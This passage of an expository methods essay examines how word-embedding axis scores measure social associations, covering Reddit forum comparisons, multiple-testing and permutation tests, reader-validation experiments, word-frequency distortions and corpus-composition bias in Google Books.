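An and colleagues used axes to compare groups of people instead of decades. They collected comments from 2016 on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of separate forums. They continued training a general embedding on each forum instead of starting from scratch, because training on one forum alone produced less accurate vectors. Accuracy on the standard analogy questions was 42.1% for vectors trained only on the forum for Bernie Sanders supporters, 59.8% for those trained only on the forum for Donald Trump supporters,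 and 67.9% for an embedding trained on 20 million comments from 200 popular forums.

The researchers continued training this larger embedding on each forum with a low learning rate so that the vectors moved slowly. On the Sanders forum, the scores of the 1,000 most common words settled after about ten passes through the text.

This procedure gives both forums the same starting point, but a word that a forum hardly uses stays close to its original vector. If a word scores similarly in two forums, they may agree about it, or both may have used it too rarely to move its vector. An and colleagues reduced this problem by cutting down the larger of two unequal collections and dropping terms that were rare in both.

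Unexpectedly, "immigration" and "minorities" scored as more positive on the Trump forum than on the Sanders forum. When the researchers read the comments, they found that Trump supporters often wrote that they agreed with or supported a ban on immigration, and these positive words had raised the score for "immigration". On an axis from disrespect to respect, most of the minority terms scored lower on the Trump forum.

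The episode supports using several axes and reading the text, as Lucy and colleagues also recommended in their study of men's online communities. But An and colleagues describe reading comments only for the result they had not expected. The same kind of accident could have affected the respect scores, which matched their expectations. Most of their other comparisons also confirmed what they already believed, for example that "god" is holier on a Christian forum than on an atheist one.

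### The most extreme of 732 axes

An and colleagues also ran an analysis without choosing axes in advance. They scored "men" on all 732 axes in two forums, one where people ask women questions and one where they ask men, and displayed the 20 axes with the largest scores. In the forum where women answer, "men" scored as more vanishing, more enthusiastic, more uncluttered and less monogamous. They thought these results matched common gender stereotypes. "Less monogamous" does match one, but "uncluttered" does not clearly match any.

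With so many axes, some will always have large scores. The cosine between a random vector and a fixed direction in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.058 for 300 dimensions. If the axes were unrelated, the chance that all 732 cosines stay below $x$ in absolute value would be

$$\left(2\,\Phi(x\sqrt{300}) - 1\right)^{732},$$

where $\Phi$ again comes from the standard bell curve. This chance is one half when $x$ is about 0.19. So a vector with no meaning at all would typically have a top score near 0.19, and even its twentieth-largest score would be about 0.13. Both would look respectable beside the scores of the ten sports on the affluence axis, none of which was larger than 0.25 in size.

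These figures are only a guide. Real axes overlap, which reduces the number of separate chances for a large score, and real word vectors are not spread evenly in all directions. A permutation test takes both facts into account. To test whether two forums differ in how they use "men", a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Pool the comments from both forums and deal them out at random into two groups of about the original sizes, keeping each author's comments together.
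2. Continue training the shared embedding on each group, exactly as for the real forums.
3. Calculate the difference between the two groups' scores for "men" on every axis, and divide it by that axis's typical difference between random groups.
4. Record the largest of the 732 results, ignoring signs.
5. Repeat the process several hundred times.

A real difference, scaled in the same way, is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima. Each maximum is taken across all 732 axes, so the threshold already accounts for searching that many. The main drawback is computing time, because every run requires training two embeddings. The published comparison of "men" does not include this test, so we don't know which of the 20 axes would pass.

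### Whether readers notice the same associations

An association can pass a permutation test even if people who read the text don't notice it. Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*. They say that a score describing the news should match the impression the text gives its readers, and they call this match semantic validity. They point out that outside facts are often the wrong standard, because if newspapers portray a minority unfairly, an accurate score should differ from the facts.

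Müller and colleagues started from an earlier study of 697,913 German news articles, which had scored ethnic and religious groups on a scale from fear to admiration. That is too many articles for anyone to read and summarize, so they built small sets of sentences instead. They chose Italians as the group because the original articles had portrayed them in a fairly balanced way.

The researchers first used SemAxis to find 200 words near each end of the axis that were not themselves words for fear or admiration, such as "escalation" for fear and "actor" for admiration. They then looked for pairs of sentences. In one pair, an Italian politician blames the government for an escalation, and a mayor fears an escalation of violence. Neither sentence says that anyone fears Italians, but "escalation" connects the two. The researchers assembled 347 pairs each for fear, admiration and a control set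 without any of the listed words. They found too few fear sentences about Italians, so they added some about Spaniards and changed the nationality to Italian.

Next, the researchers removed all other mentions of Italians from the news corpus, inserted one set of sentences and trained a GloVe embedding. They did this 100 times for each set, because a word with only about 300 mentions gets an unstable vector. The median scores were in the expected order, with the control set between the other two and closer to admiration. This was an easy test, because they had selected the sentences with an axis built from the same emotion words as the score.

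In a final, harder test, 1,937 volunteers from a German-language survey panel each read 25 of the pairs and rated, on seven-point scales, how positively the sentences portrayed Italians and how much admiration and fear they expressed. Which set people had read accounted for 20% of the variance in ratings of positivity, 21% in ratings of admiration and 16% in ratings of fear. The researchers had planned the study to detect effects of 2%.

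Contrary to the prediction, readers of the admiration set saw no less fear of Italians than readers of the control set did, but the fear set did make Italians seem less admired. Fear and admiration are therefore not simply two ends of one scale. When a group's score moves towards admiration, writers may have expressed more admiration or less fear. Reporting the group's closeness to each pole separately would help distinguish these, as with the African and European names.

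The experiment supports axis-based work fairly directly. Its score is the difference between a word's average cosines with the two poles, divided by the standard deviation of those cosines. The difference alone ranks words as SemAxis does. But the test covered only one group and one contrast, and the researchers chose sentences that differed strongly. Most readers were also highly educated, with 83.5% holding Germany's highest school-leaving certificate. With only three sets of sentences, Müller and colleagues could not tell whether equal steps in the score correspond to equal steps in readers' impressions.

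Researchers could use the same design for class by taking a sport with a mid-range affluence score, surrounding it with words from either the rich or the poor end of the axis, and asking readers how upper class it seems.

### How word frequency distorts scores

The three sets of texts about Italians mentioned Italians about equally often. Real collections rarely match this closely, and a difference in frequency alone can change a score.

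Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, showed that gender scores can depend on word frequency by shuffling the words of the English Wikipedia. Shuffling preserved each word's frequency but removed its context, so a sound measure should have shown no gender associations. They scored each word by its average cosine with eight female words minus its average cosine with eight male words. With both word2vec and GloVe, common words still scored as more male, and the effect was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. With GloVe, rare words scored as more female.

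This is probably because embeddings record word frequency as well as meaning. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times, so common words resemble "he" partly because they are common.

In a second experiment, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) changed the frequency of one pole word in ordinary text. The researchers deleted random sentences containing "he" until only 10,000 occurrences of the word were left. The remaining sentences still showed typical uses of "he", but the scores changed greatly. In the GloVe vectors, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess". Scores on an axis from "poor" to "rich" shifted in the same way when the researchers varied the number of sentences with "poor". With word2vec, the distortion mainly affected very common words.

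These experiments used one word at each pole. Averaging many pairs can reduce the distortion, but not when the rarer word is almost always at the same pole, as is probably the case for the education pairs.

Changes in word frequency can also create a false trend. Pechenick and colleagues found that "she" became more common and "he" less common in the newer fiction section of Google Books between the 1950s and the 1980s. This changed the frequency gap between the two ends of a gender axis, which could move words along the axis even if writers described men and women exactly as before.

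Word frequency can also create false differences between places. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022) examined a measure that compares how close Black and white names are to pleasant and unpleasant words in social media posts. The embeddings placed rare words near negative ones. Black names are rarer in posts from regions where few Black Americans live, so those regions appeared more prejudiced. The scores correlated with other signs of racial bias, but only through the frequency of the names, so the correlation could easily be mistaken for evidence that the measure worked.

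Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing pole words with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents until the two poles balance. Another option is to count directly. If $P(x \mid A)$ is the probability of finding word $x$ near the words in list $A$, the score is

$$\log \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid B)}.$$

In the shuffled Wikipedia text, this measure did not clearly depend on word frequency, though it leaned slightly male for all words. However, it misses indirect associations, which are the main reason to use an embedding, and it is noisy for rare words.

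A researcher could directly check the trend in the history of class by shuffling each decade's words, retraining the ten embeddings and measuring the same angles. If education and affluence also moved closer together in the shuffled text, word frequency would explain part of the trend.

### Which texts are in the collection

A collection can also change because different kinds of books enter it. Pechenick and colleagues describe Google Books as a library with one copy of each book, so a bestseller counts no more than an unread report. Most of the books came from university libraries. Scientific writing made up a growing share of the collection during the twentieth century. In the 1960s, "Figure", capitalized as in a chart caption, became more common than "figure". Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the two parentheses changed in frequency more than any other characters.

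Of the English collections they examined, only the second version of the fiction section was largely free of this influence. They conclude that most existing claims drawn from Google Books are in doubt and advise researchers to use that version or correct for the bias.

Their evidence concerns word frequencies, but the problem also affects embeddings because a word's vector reflects all the contexts in which it occurs. Suppose the cosine between education and affluence is 0.1 in novels and 0.4 in academic books, and that mixing the two gives roughly a weighted average. If the share of academic text rises from 20% to 60%, the cosine rises from 0.16 to 0.28, and the link appears to have strengthened even though neither novelists nor academics changed how they write.

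The growth of medical writing might also explain why "patient" and "expectancy" ended up among the words for workers. Four of the 20 pairs on the employment axis have "staff" at the worker end, and hospital reports mention staff and patients together. "Expectancy" usually follows "life". If so, the axis was picking up a change in the kinds of books rather than in ideas about work.

Kozlowski and colleagues acknowledge the criticism of the corpus, but reply that embeddings need a great deal of text and no other historical collection in English is as large. They also limit their claims to a relatively elite "literary public", whose ideas about class matter because they spread widely. Poor and marginalised people rarely got their views into these books. The researchers add that the match with their Mechanical Turk survey suggests many of the associations are also common among the general public.

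Limiting the claims in this way makes clear whose associations the scores describe, but it does not make the decades comparable. The writers of 1905 and 1995 may both count as a literary public but include different proportions of scientists. The obvious test would be to repeat the analysis on the second fiction section. That section is much smaller, and prolific novelists such as Sinclair affect it more, so a weaker trend there would be hard to interpret. A trend of similar strength would be good evidence that academic books did not cause the original trend.

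The Reddit comparisons have similar limits. An and colleagues assume that the users of the two political forums are supporters, because both forums banned critics. The assumption is reasonable, but people who post there are not typical of a candidate's voters. The archive they used also lacks some comments. They expect the gaps to matter little for a study of word meanings, but did not test this.

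### Why a present-day survey cannot validate a trend

The modern survey by Kozlowski and colleagues showed that the scores can rank items in roughly the same order as people do. But the scores can show a historical trend only if changes in them reflect changes in the association.

Let $m_t(w)$ be the true association of word $w$ in decade $t$, and suppose that the score is

$$x_t(w) = a_t + b_t\,m_t(w) + e_t(w),$$

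where $e$ is noise, $a_t$ shifts all the scores in a decade and $b_t$ stretches them. A correlation within one decade does not depend on $a_t$, but if $a_t$ rises from 0 to 0.05, every word seems to have become richer. A bathroom scale that reads one kilo more each year has the same fault. It ranks the members of a family correctly every time and still suggests that they are all gaining weight.

Changes in word frequency or in the mix of books could cause such shifts. Comparing words' ranks within each decade removes any shift that affects all words equally, though not one that affects only common words or only academic ones.

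The survey also left most of the historical analysis untested. It covered only class, gender and race, so there are no ratings for the education, cultivation, status or employment axes. It tested where words fall on each axis, but the main findings concern the angles between axes. The 1958 ratings show that the method works on older books, but ratings from one past date cannot validate a change over time either.

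The researchers rightly decided against weighting the pairs of pole words to fit the modern survey better, reasoning that the best weights probably change over time and that "we can field no surveys in the past".

However, two surveys do cover the same words. Boutyline and Johnston repeated the 1958 survey with a modern sample, so a researcher could compare the change in each word's ratings with the change in its scores between books of the 1950s and recent books. If the two sets of changes correlated, the method could track change on those scales. The correlations would probably be modest, because most words' connotations have changed little and much of each difference would be noise. None of the 1958 scales measures education or cultivation, so even a good result would support the trend in class only indirectly.
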